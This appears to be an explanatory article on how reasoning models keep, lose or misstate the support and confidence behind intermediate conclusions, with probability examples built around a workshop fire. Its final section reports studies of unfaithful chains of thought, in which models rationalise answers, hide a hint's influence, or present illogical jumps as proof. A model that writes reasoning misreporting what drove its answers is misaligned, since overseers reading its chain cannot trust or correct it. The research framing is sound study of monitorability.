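# Tracking the support behind intermediate conclusions in long model reasoning

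## What it means to keep track of a conclusion's support

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far, picks one, and adds it to the text. A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes between a question and its final answer. Researchers found in 2022 that asking models to write one, with a prompt such as "Let's think step by step", made them much better at reasoning tasks. Developers then began training language models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. These are called *reasoning models*.

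In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to reward. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prominent published recipes reward mainly the outcome. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for instance, rewarded a correct answer in the right format and did not score the reasoning. This kind of training favours reasoning that reaches a rewarded answer, but it puts no direct pressure on any single step to follow from the steps before it.

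The model still uses the chain to reason, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a form of working memory. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, the computation for each token runs upward through a stack of layers, and a result computed near the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down. A long enough line of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text. As it reasons, the model reaches *intermediate conclusions*, claims that it then uses as premises for later ones.

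A written claim doesn't show how sure the model was unless the model includes a hedge. If a model was 60% sure of something on line 3 but wrote it as a plain statement, the text it reads at line 40 gives no sign of the doubt. But at line 40 the model can also draw on its activations (the numbers its layers computed) from line 3, and those may hold some trace of the doubt.

Anthropic researchers tested something close to this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. They put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's answer, and the model described it as an accident. When they also inserted the internal pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the answer, the model described the word as intended. Its response therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text. The researchers call this capacity "highly unreliable and context-dependent",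 so it might help a model keep track of doubts about a conclusion, but it can't be relied on to do so.

### From "probably the cable" to "since the cable is faulty"

Suppose an investigator looking into a workshop fire writes in a notebook on Monday, "Started near the bench. Probably the cable." On Wednesday the investigator writes, "Since the cable is faulty, the supplier's other customers are at risk," and on Friday drafts a recall notice. Nobody examined the cable between Monday and Wednesday, but the word "probably" dropped out. Wednesday's note and the recall notice both treat the faulty cable as established, although Monday's evidence only made it probable.

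Software that rewrites text can do the same thing. AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, often store short notes for later use. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and whose memory system stores "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026." Kwon distinguishes losing the basis of the claim, which makes the memory uncorrectable because nobody can check it later, from losing the hedge, which makes the memory falsely confident.

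How a doubt is written affects whether it survives. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had a model compress eight notes into 25 words. The model stored a claim as bare fact 28% of the time when the doubt followed it in brackets, compared with 11% when the doubt had its own labelled field. These figures come from one model at one level of compression, though labels also did better on a second model. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe the general mechanism by which doubt is lost when one component of an agent passes work to another. A component with nearly equal confidence in two options can pass on exactly the same text as one with high confidence in a single option, so the recipient cannot tell the two cases apart.

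These cases are only analogous to a single chain of thought. The reader of a stored note or a handoff cannot access the writer's activations, whereas a model continuing its own chain still can, though whether it uses them is an empirical question.

### Truth, confidence, basis and strength

One can ask four things about the investigator's claim: whether the cable was faulty, how sure the investigator is that it was, what the claim rests on (a scorch mark, a colleague's hunch, the supplier's record), and how good a reason those things give for believing it. The *support* for a claim covers the last two, meaning the premises and inferences behind it and how strong a reason they provide.

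*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) formally defines the warrant of a claim as the observations that ground it together with the rules of inference that lead from them to the claim. One warrant is stronger than another if it contains everything in the other and something more. Laundering is a move from a weak warrant to a stronger one with no new inference. This fits the notebook case, where no observation or argument was added on Wednesday. The definition gives only a partial ordering, so it can rank a scorch mark plus a laboratory test above the scorch mark alone, but it can't rank one laboratory test against three witnesses. Most experimental work instead grades claims with probabilities, which allow any two claims to be compared but don't record the support behind them.

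A model can be right to be confident in a conclusion that its written premises don't support. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) uses the dates of Einstein's life in an example. In an adapted version, a chain of reasoning says that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at the age of 66, so he died in 1955. The year is correct, and a model that has seen the date thousands of times in training is right to be almost certain of it. But the written premises don't lead to that conclusion, because 1879 plus 66 is 1945.

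The claim does seem to have support in what the model learned during training, which explains why the confidence is justified. But that doesn't help anyone who works from the chain, because they see a different basis there. Someone who later corrects the age to 76 would think they were changing the grounds for the conclusion, and someone who reuses the age of 66 elsewhere will repeat the error.

Puduppully and colleagues measured how often right answers come with invalid chains of reasoning. They trained very small models from scratch on iGSM, a synthetic set of school arithmetic problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. On problems like those in training, right answers and valid chains almost always occurred together. On the hardest problems, well beyond the training range, 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid chain. More than half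 of those chains passed every check of syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. If two quantities in a problem both equal 21, a step can add the wrong one and still get the right number.

Models this small are weak evidence of how often current systems do the same, and the authors add that an invalid written chain does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model. But the gap also appears beyond toy models. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark of olympiad-level problems on which the rate of invalid chains behind correct answers reached 51.8%.

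A model's confidence in a conclusion can also change when its support has not. In an experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model that handles both images and text answered a question, then reasoned and answered again with its earlier answers still in view. After one round, the probability it gave its answer was close to 1, but its accuracy had not improved. Kolter, Risteski and Raghunathan (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, report a related pattern in which a model commits to an answer early and uses its remaining tokens to rationalise it, so the stated support comes after the confidence.

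### Four requirements

*Support tracking* means keeping a record of a claim's support and letting that record govern what one later builds on the claim. It comes to four requirements:

1. Know which premises the claim rests on.
2. Grade how strongly they support it.
3. Pass that grade on to whatever uses the claim as a premise.
4. Revise the claim, and what depends on it, when a premise goes.

The rules of probability determine how far the grade should drop from one claim to the next. The fourth requirement covers finding out that a premise was false, and also *support withdrawal*, in which a conclusion loses a reason for it without gaining a reason against it. For example, if a witness withdraws a statement without saying the opposite, the investigator has less reason to blame the cable but no new reason to clear it.

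An investigator can meet some of these requirements and fail others. One keeps a careful list of sources but never says how good they are. Another writes "cable, 70%" on Monday and orders the recall on Friday as if it were 100%. A third carries the 70% through every page without noting where it came from, and when the laboratory reports that it tested the wrong cable, this investigator can't tell whether the 70% depended on that test. An investigator with complete notes may still not reopen them after the laboratory's report. The fourth requirement depends on the first, because without a record of what rests on what, the only safe way to revise is to start again.

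Real systems, too, can meet one requirement better than another. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave agents a stored claim in different wordings and observed how they used it. The agents generally discounted a claim marked "probably" and acted on a flat assertion, though most of them treated "reportedly" like a flat assertion too. Whether the claim came with a source, and which source, made little difference. The agents thus responded imperfectly to a grade expressed in the wording and almost ignored the basis.

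A model would still be tracking support if it kept the grades in its activations, rather than in writing, and acted on them. Tracking does not guarantee a true conclusion, because a well-kept record of misleading evidence can still lead to a false one.

### Calibration and AUROC

Experiments on confidence mostly report two measures. The first, *calibration*, is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. If a model rates ten claims at 80% and eight are true, it is calibrated on them. If only five are true, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

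*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates right cases from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right case scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a model gives scores of 90%, 80% and 60% to three correct steps, and 70% and 50% to two incorrect ones. The correct step scores higher in five of the six pairs of a correct and an incorrect step, all except 60% against 70%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score does no better than chance.

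A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, score methods for estimating uncertainty on ranking and calibration separately. If the model in the example had given all five steps 60%, it would have been perfectly calibrated, because three of the five were correct. But its AUROC would have been 0.5, and nobody could have used its scores to find the wrong steps. Halving every score in the original example leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but ruins the calibration.

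A model can report two kinds of confidence in a chain of thought. *Step confidence* is the probability that one particular step is correct, and *chain confidence* is the probability that all the steps so far are correct. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters state both numbers after every step of a mathematics problem. At the first mistake in a chain, average chain confidence was between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model. The AUROC, for steps at the same position in their chains, ranged from 0.500 to 0.561. The high confidence is a failure of calibration. The low AUROC is worse for anyone hoping to catch errors this way, because rescaling the numbers would not fix it. The models tested were small, well behind the current frontier, and not reasoning models.

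Both measures compare confidence with truth. They don't cover the support for a claim, so good scores on both would leave the first and fourth requirements untested.

### Three kinds of faulty step

"Correct step" is ambiguous in another way, which *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with an algebra problem. The distinction matters for the paper's checker, which judges each step only against claims that have already passed. The problem gives the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and the reasoning chain continues as follows.

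| What the chain states | What went wrong | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 | The problem has 2/5; the model miscopied it | Ungrounded step |
| 5x = 9x − 20 | Multiplying out gives 9x − 21 | Invalid step |
| x = 5 | Nothing in this step; it follows from the line above | Propagated error |

An *ungrounded step* misstates the material the chain started from. An *invalid step* doesn't follow from its premises. A *propagated error* is a false claim that follows validly from an earlier mistake. Propagated errors matter most for support tracking because inspecting the step alone won't reveal them. At x = 5 (the correct answer is x = 14), high step confidence is appropriate if it means confidence that the step follows from the one before, but chain confidence should by then be close to zero.

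Researchers do not agree on how to label a step that follows validly from an earlier mistake. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to judge facts and logic separately. One chain gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas is bigger. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the annotators were to mark the conclusion as logically correct. If the earlier mistake is one of logic, the scheme leaves the logical correctness of later steps undefined. By contrast, You and colleagues would call the conclusion about Texas unsound if the problem itself had supplied the right figure. In the measures that pool all steps, Theron counts every step from the first error onward as off track. This suits chain confidence, but for step confidence it penalizes a model that correctly reports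 a valid inference. Two experiments can therefore give the same model different error-detection scores on the same chains.

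## How doubt should pass from premises to conclusions

Suppose the investigator of the workshop fire sets out the case for a recall in four steps, with a step confidence beside each.

1. The cable started the fire (0.9).
2. The cable came from the supplier named on the invoice (0.9).
3. The cable's insulation was already defective when it left the factory (0.8).
4. The supplier sold cable from the same batch to other customers (0.9).

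If all four steps are right, other customers are at risk. Chain confidence has to be lower than about 90%, because it requires all four steps to be right. A reader could easily come away about 90% sure, since none of the figures looks alarming. How far chain confidence falls below that depends on what the investigator meant by the numbers.

### From step confidence to chain confidence

Usually each number takes the earlier steps for granted. On that reading, the 0.8 is the probability that the insulation was defective given that the cable started the fire and came from this supplier. Chain confidence is then the product:

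0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.583

To see why, imagine 1,000 fires with exactly this evidence. The cable started 900 of them. In 810 of those 900 it came from the named supplier, in 648 of those 810 the insulation was defective from the factory, and in about 583 of those 648 the supplier had sold the batch to others. This is the chain rule of probability, which doesn't require the steps to be independent because each proportion is calculated only among the fires left after the previous step.

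Now suppose four specialists each graded one step without assuming anything about the other three. Their grades limit chain confidence but don't fully determine it. It can't be above 0.8, the grade for step 3, because step 3 is right whenever all four steps are right.

The lower limit comes from adding up the doubts, which are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The chain fails if at least one step is wrong. Adding the doubts counts every such case at least once, and counts a case twice if two steps are wrong, so the probability of failure is at most 0.5 and chain confidence is at least 0.5. The philosopher Ernest Adams likewise showed that the uncertainty of the conclusion of any deductively valid argument never exceeds the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

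Chain confidence can reach either limit. Suppose there are ten equally likely accounts of the fire. If step 1 is wrong in one account, step 2 in another, step 3 in two more and step 4 in a fifth, five of the ten accounts contain no mistake, so chain confidence is 50%. But if step 3 is wrong in two accounts and each of the other steps is wrong in only one of those two, eight accounts contain no mistake, so chain confidence is 80%.

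| Way of combining the four numbers | Chain confidence | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the summed doubts | 0.5 | No two steps are ever wrong together |
| Product | 0.583 | Each number assumes the earlier steps are right, or the steps fail independently |
| Lowest number | 0.8 | The other steps are wrong only when the weakest one is |

For a long chain, the limits are so far apart that they are almost useless. With a hundred steps at 0.99 each, the product is 0.37, but the limits are 0 and 0.99. A list of step confidences is therefore of little use unless the assumptions behind each number are clear.

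On either reading, confidence in a chain of reasoning can't exceed confidence in its least certain step. Adding a step also can't raise it, unless the new step gives a reason to reassess the earlier ones, as a successful check would. Both rules are easy to apply to a model's own running confidence.

### A broken chain can end in a true conclusion

The investigator wants to know whether other customers are at risk, which can be true even if one of the four steps is wrong. For example, if a cigarette started the fire, step 1 is wrong, but the batch may still be defective.

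If there is a 30% chance that other customers are at risk even when the chain contains a mistake, the probability of the conclusion is 0.583 + 0.3 × 0.417, or about 0.71. For a yes-or-no question where a chain with a mistake still gives the right answer half the time, it would be 0.79. For a problem whose answer is a long number, a chain with a mistake will almost never give the right answer, so the probability stays near 0.583.

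The same reasoning works for a single link. Let *a* be the probability of a conclusion C if its premise is true, and *b* the probability of C if the premise is false. Then

P(C) = *a* × P(premise) + *b* × (1 − P(premise)) = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × P(premise)

The difference *a* − *b* measures how much the conclusion depends on the premise. If it is zero, the premise is irrelevant, even if someone cites it confidently.

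Suppose each conclusion is the premise for the next, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2 at every link, and each claim depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. If the first premise has probability 0.9, the next claim has probability 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.83. The next two have probabilities 0.78 and 0.75, and the sequence approaches *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*), or about 0.67, the value that the formula leaves unchanged. After ten links, the last claim still has a probability of about 0.67, but the probability that the first premise and every later claim are all true is at most 0.9 to the eleventh power, or about 0.31.

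So doubt can level off instead of growing until failure is certain. C. I. Lewis argued in 1929 that if every premise is merely probable, the probability of the conclusion is a product of endlessly many factors below one and must shrink to zero, so knowledge has to rest on something certain. Bertrand Russell made the same argument in 1948. Hans Reichenbach pointed out that both had left out the second term, the chance that the conclusion is true although its premise is false. Russell conceded the mistake in a letter, but Lewis did not, and asked for a proof that such a chain could converge on anything but zero. The sequence above is an example of a chain that converges on a value above zero.

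The level at which doubt settles depends little on the evidence at the start of the chain, though. In the example, each link multiplies the influence of the first premise by 0.7. After ten links, changing the first premise from certainly false to certainly true changes the conclusion's probability by less than 3 percentage points. The final 0.67 is roughly what one should have believed without the starting evidence, so withdrawing that evidence should hardly change it.

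Mathematical reasoning is different because *b* is usually close to zero. If an intermediate value is wrong, anything correctly calculated from it will nearly always be wrong too. The second term then adds almost nothing, so the product is close to right for the conclusion as well as for the chain.

### Shared sources and separate lines of support

Suppose the investigator took both step 2 and step 4 from the invoice, which names the supplier and lists the other buyers of the batch. Both steps are right if the invoice is genuine and wrong if it is a mix-up. The probability that both are right is then 0.9, whereas multiplying their separate probabilities would give 0.81. If the remaining steps are independent, chain confidence is 0.648 rather than 0.583. An investigator who grades each step assuming the earlier ones are right gets this result automatically, because if step 2 is right, the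 invoice must be genuine and step 4 should get a 1.

A shared source has the opposite effect when two pieces of evidence each support the same claim directly. Suppose two witnesses report sparks from the cable, and each report multiplies the odds that the cable started the fire by four. From even odds, two independent reports give 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second witness is only repeating the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. Treating dependent reports as independent therefore overstates the support for a claim, whereas treating dependent steps in a chain as independent understates it.

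Wrongly assuming that events are independent can have terrible consequences. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes the case of Sally Clark, an English mother whom police arrested after her two baby sons died about a year apart. At her trial, an expert witness squared the chance of one unexplained infant death in such a family, about 1 in 8,500, to get 1 in 73 million. Squaring is valid only if one death doesn't change the risk of another, but brothers share genes and a home. Clark went to prison, and an appeal court quashed her conviction in 2003.

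Several weak arguments can together give strong support to a conclusion if they are independent. Five independent arguments that each double the odds will take an even chance to 32 to 1, or 97%. But the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing many alternative ways for something to come true can inflate its estimated probability. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one works is 18%. Someone who rounds each chance up to 10% gets 65%.

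### The lottery paradox and the weakest link

Treating a claim as true once it is probable enough is a common shortcut, but it can lead to false conclusions, as Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Someone who accepts any claim with a probability above 0.99 would therefore accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together, these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

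Adams's bound explains the result. Each of the thousand claims has a doubt of 0.001, so their doubts add up to 1 and the lower limit on the conjunction's probability is 0. The lottery reaches that limit because no two of the claims can be wrong together.

Two claims can each be probable even when their conjunction is not. If A and B each have probability 0.6, the probability that both are true is 0.36 if they are independent, and can be as low as 0.2 if they are not. Kyburg called the habit of conjoining such claims "conjunctivitis". A chain of thought that states each likely step as a fact risks the same error, because every later step can draw on all the earlier ones.

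John Pollock, a philosopher who studied reasons that new information can overturn, graded support differently. His weakest-link rule gives a conclusion the same support as the weakest premise or inference behind it. The recall would get 0.8, even after fifty more steps at 0.9. Pollock did not think of these grades as probabilities. He considered an engineer who designs a bridge using a hundred independent pieces of information, each 99% probable. The probability that they are all correct is only 0.37, but Pollock argued that if this made it unreasonable to rely on them together, engineers could not build bridges.

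The example is compatible with the product rule, because the engineer doesn't need all hundred figures to be exactly right. Engineers add safety margins, so the bridge will usually stand even if several figures are off. In the terms used above, *b* is high. The lottery is a problem for the weakest-link rule, which on its own would give "no ticket will win" a grade of 0.999. Pollock handled lotteries with a separate principle, under which the thousand claims defeat one another and none is justified.

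The weakest-link rule is still useful because it gives the correct upper limit on confidence in a chain. It also works when the grades are words such as "strong" and "weak", which can't be multiplied, so it is attractive for scoring arguments in graphs. But it ignores length, so it gives a four-step argument and a four-hundred-step one the same score if their worst steps are equally bad. When a chain is long and its steps can fail separately, I see no way to defend using the rule to estimate whether the chain is sound.

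### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump had to pass and given him a 50% chance at each. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, cited this as an example of the "multiple stage fallacy", his name for breaking an event into stages, multiplying their probabilities, and trusting the tiny result. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of winning the nomination.

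Yudkowsky blames three errors. People multiply probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier stages having happened. Silver, for example, probably judged the later stages using his 2015 view of Trump rather than the view he would hold after watching Trump win four times. People also forget that some stages may be unnecessary because the outcome can be reached in other ways. And they prefer middling numbers, so anyone can push a probability towards zero by listing more stages. If ten stages each have a true probability of 0.97, the product is 0.74, but a cautious person who writes 0.85 for each gets 0.20.

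Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agrees that people can misuse the method. He defends his own estimate, saying that his probabilities were conditional and that he left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one reader quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

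Another reader there explained why conditioning is hard even for someone who means to do it. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later steps more likely too. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to re-estimate about thirty numbers on the assumption that this unlikely success had happened.

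The chain rule is a theorem, and none of this refutes it. Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way goes too far, but the objection to the inputs is good, and it applies to anyone who scores a model's chain of thought by multiplying the scores of its steps. Two hundred steps at 0.97 each give a chain confidence of 0.002. If the model usually gets such problems right, the scores are too low, or the model catches its mistakes, or many of the steps don't affect the answer.

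### One long chain or many weak arguments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distrusts long chains for a different reason. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) contrasts two ways of deciding. Sequence thinking means taking a best guess on each of a series of questions within a single model of the world and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking means considering what several perspectives imply about the decision and giving less weight to those that seem likely to change with more information.

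Karnofsky worries most about conditions that nobody thought of. The economist Robin Hanson had listed ten propositions in favour of signing up for cryonics, each with a probability of 50 to 80%. Ten steps at 80% give a product of about 11%. If one of them actually had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the product would be around one in a million. A missing condition with a probability that low would reduce the product just as much, and readers couldn't detect it from the written argument.

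Karnofsky thinks long chains tend to make an outcome look too likely, and Yudkowsky thinks they make it look too unlikely. Both can be right, since omitted steps make the product of the step probabilities too high and overly cautious probabilities make it too low. Omitted steps are the bigger danger when someone checks a model's chain of thought one written step at a time, because a proof that overlooks a case can still score 0.99 on every line.

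Cluster thinking also has weaknesses. If the perspectives share a source, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Limiting the weight of uncertain arguments also means that a shaky argument for a 100,000-fold benefit counts no more than a shaky argument for a tenfold one. This protects against mistaken estimates but undervalues large benefits that are real. In mathematics, one valid chain of reasoning is enough to prove a theorem, while several hints that it is true are not.

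Cluster thinking also conflicts with support tracking. GiveWell admits that it is hard to describe explicitly and often leads to a recommendation whose exact reasons the thinker can't give. That makes it hard to know what to revise when a premise is dropped. Karnofsky recommends sequence thinking for discussion and reflection, because it exposes the assumptions, but prefers cluster thinking for the final choice. A reasoner could do something similar by keeping the chain as a record and using independent checks to decide how much to trust its conclusion.

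### People who treat a best guess as certain

In the 1970s psychologists ran experiments on *multistage inference*, in which people draw a conclusion from a premise that is only probable. The fire example shows why this is hard. Suppose a certain residue turns up after 90% of cable fires and 10% of other fires. Finding it multiplies the odds of a cable fire by 9. But if the investigator has only a test for the residue, and the test is right 70% of the time, it comes back positive with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 after a cable fire and 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34 after another fire. A positive test therefore multiplies the odds of a cable fire by only about 1.9.

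Few people would guess that a 70% reliable test weakens the evidence so much. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, describes two shortcuts they might take. In the "as if" strategy, people treat the report as perfectly reliable and keep the full 9 to 1. In the "best guess" strategy, they assume the most likely state of affairs (the residue is there), work out what follows, and then reduce the result a little for unreliability. Multiplying 9 by 0.7, for instance, gives 6.3 to 1, which is still more than three times too strong. Steiger and Gettys wrote about "best guess errors" in 1972, and Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) took up the same idea in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*.

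Johnson's subjects were 22 soldiers who had just trained as image interpreters. They read reports from sources of stated reliability and gave odds on two hypotheses. With reliable sources, they claimed less certainty than the evidence justified. But as reliability fell, they lowered their odds much more slowly than they should have, and at the lowest level the odds were generally too high. The pattern of their answers and their descriptions of their methods suggested that they accounted for doubt about the source by using reliability as a multiplier, which is the wrong rule.

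A second experiment, reported in Johnson and Halpin's *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (1974), varied the number of stages. Eighteen enlisted men worked through 24 problems about the type of an unidentified army division. They had information about the division itself, one of its battalions, or only a company, so they had to reason through zero, one or two intermediate stages respectively. The more stages there were, the more extreme their estimates became compared with the correct ones. Long model reasoning raises the same worry, but the groups in this experiment were small and two intermediate stages make a very short chain.

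Johnson and Halpin also tried a remedy with intelligence officers. An officer judged how each message bore on the nearest intermediate question, and a computer used these judgments to work out the enemy's likely course of action. Officers with this help identified the right course earlier than those without it. The researchers warn that the officers were given the intermediate probabilities, which may have given them an advantage.

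People still often settle on one possibility. In experiments reported in *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026), participants saw data that more than one process could have produced. The most common way of updating was to give full weight to the process that fitted the data best and none to the others.

### Language models on "probably", "might" and "must"

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested how two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, respond to unreliable support. It gave them school mathematics problems together with worked solutions. When the solution was correct, both models stated about 99% confidence in their answers. When the solution reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, GPT-3.5, the weaker model, still stated 99%, while GPT-4o's confidence fell to 83%.

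Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) test the rules in this section most directly, in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They generated 14,320 short yes-or-no questions about inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must", and put them to 29 models. In a typical question, Savir will probably be at the party and Ashwin will probably be there, and the model must say whether it is probable that both will. The correct answer is no, because each claim could have a probability of 0.6 while the probability of both is below 0.5.

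Accuracy across the models was lowest on that inference, at 42.8%. It was 68.3% on the move from "probably" to "certainly", which is what happens when a hedge is dropped, and 69.5% on a valid step that carries doubt forward correctly (if A then B, probably A, so probably B). Many models tended to answer yes, or tended to answer no, whatever the question. To correct for this, Hasan and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy on questions where the answer was yes or on those where it was no, whichever was lower. Random guessing would score 0.5, and only nine of the 29 models beat that.

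These results make the best models look worse than they are. Many of the questions were negated, some in ways that are ambiguous in ordinary English. "Does it not follow that...?" can invite agreement, and accuracy on that wording fell to 29%. On the plain version of the "probably both" question, Claude Opus 4.7 and the largest Gemma 4 model rejected the bad inference at least 99% of the time. The panel also included many very small models. The researchers switched off chain-of-thought reasoning wherever they could, so the scores reflect immediate answers rather than extended reasoning.

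The sensitivity to wording is harder to explain away, because it also appears in plain questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the "probably both" inference 96.5% of the time when it concerned two people at one event, but 56.5% of the time when it concerned one person who would probably attend and would probably give a presentation. The same change lowered the rejection rate of the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 from 100% to 4%. The logic is identical in the two versions. A reader might reasonably suspect that someone who gives a presentation is also attending, so that the two claims are far from independent, but a dependence that the question doesn't state is not enough to make the inference valid.

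## Whether the written steps carry the conclusion

Suppose the investigator of the workshop fire decided on the recall because the same supplier had sold bad cable years ago, and only then wrote the four-step case, which never mentions that incident. The chain confidence of 0.583 would measure the strength of the written case, but not the support for the decision. A model's chain of thought can mislead in the same way. If the model's answer didn't come from the written argument, even an accurate estimate of that argument's strength doesn't measure the answer's support.

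A model's written reasoning can determine its answer without accurately reporting the computation behind it, and the reverse is also possible. A model might pick a number for an unstated reason, write it down and build on it. The text would then determine the answer but misreport where the answer came from. Or a model might solve an easy sum internally and then write out the same working, in which case the text would be accurate but changing it would not affect the answer. Researchers usually call accurate reporting *faithfulness*. Many of their experiments instead test whether the text determines the answer, because they can edit the text and see whether the answer changes, but cannot yet read a model's full computation to compare it with the text.

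Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that even a faithful chain may not help a reader catch mistakes. They studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looking for security flaws in code. When they blocked the internal pattern associated with the written step of identifying a flaw, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they blocked random patterns. This is weak evidence that the written step matched something the model used. But a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, even when given the right answer, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%.

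### Hints and contradictory answers

In a common test of faithfulness, the researcher adds a hint such as "an expert thinks the answer is B", finds the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, and checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. Results vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models reported using the hint in 1 to 20% of cases, and work by Young in which faithfulness across 12 open-weight models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

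In these tests, researchers know what influenced the model, but only for one planted cue and one predefined behaviour, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes. The hint can also change how the model reasons. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 everyday moral disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that durably changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points, compared with only 15% with a hint. The hint had mostly settled the answer before the reasoning began, so a low rate of admitting the hint's influence may be weak evidence about reasoning on ordinary questions.

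Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, avoided hints by asking each question in both directions. When asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, Gemini 2.5 Flash said no in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning correctly that the river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so they lie in different hemispheres. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it also said no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the printed example of this second answer, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

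The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models and counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model contradicted itself often and in line with its general lean towards yes or no on that kind of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. These models are now old. With a longer thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly because it invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

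Arcuschin and colleagues concede that the wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and that honest reasoning from different facts could produce the same pattern. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias towards one answer in the model's activations before it wrote anything. On either account, the arguments are poor support for the answers, because someone who read only one of the two Gemini chains would see a plausible case and no sign that the model would generate an argument for the opposite conclusion if the question were reversed.

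Researchers found models reaching correct answers to hard mathematics problems by an illogical jump and presenting the result as proved. When the researchers showed the same model that step separately, it classified it as illogical.

### Cutting the chain short and altering a step

Many later experiments build on tests that Lanham, Chen and colleagues described in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant that predated reasoning models, and its chains averaged four sentences. In one test, they cut the chain after each sentence and asked for an answer. The model's answer with the full chain differed from its answer with no chain more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. In another test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write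 the rest of the chain. This test ranked the tasks in nearly the same order.

They also replaced the whole chain with dots to test whether the model just needed more room to compute, but accuracy didn't improve. Rewording the chain made little difference to performance, so the model wasn't hiding useful information in its phrasing. On most tasks, larger models relied on their chains less. These measurements are now out of date, but the methods are still usable.

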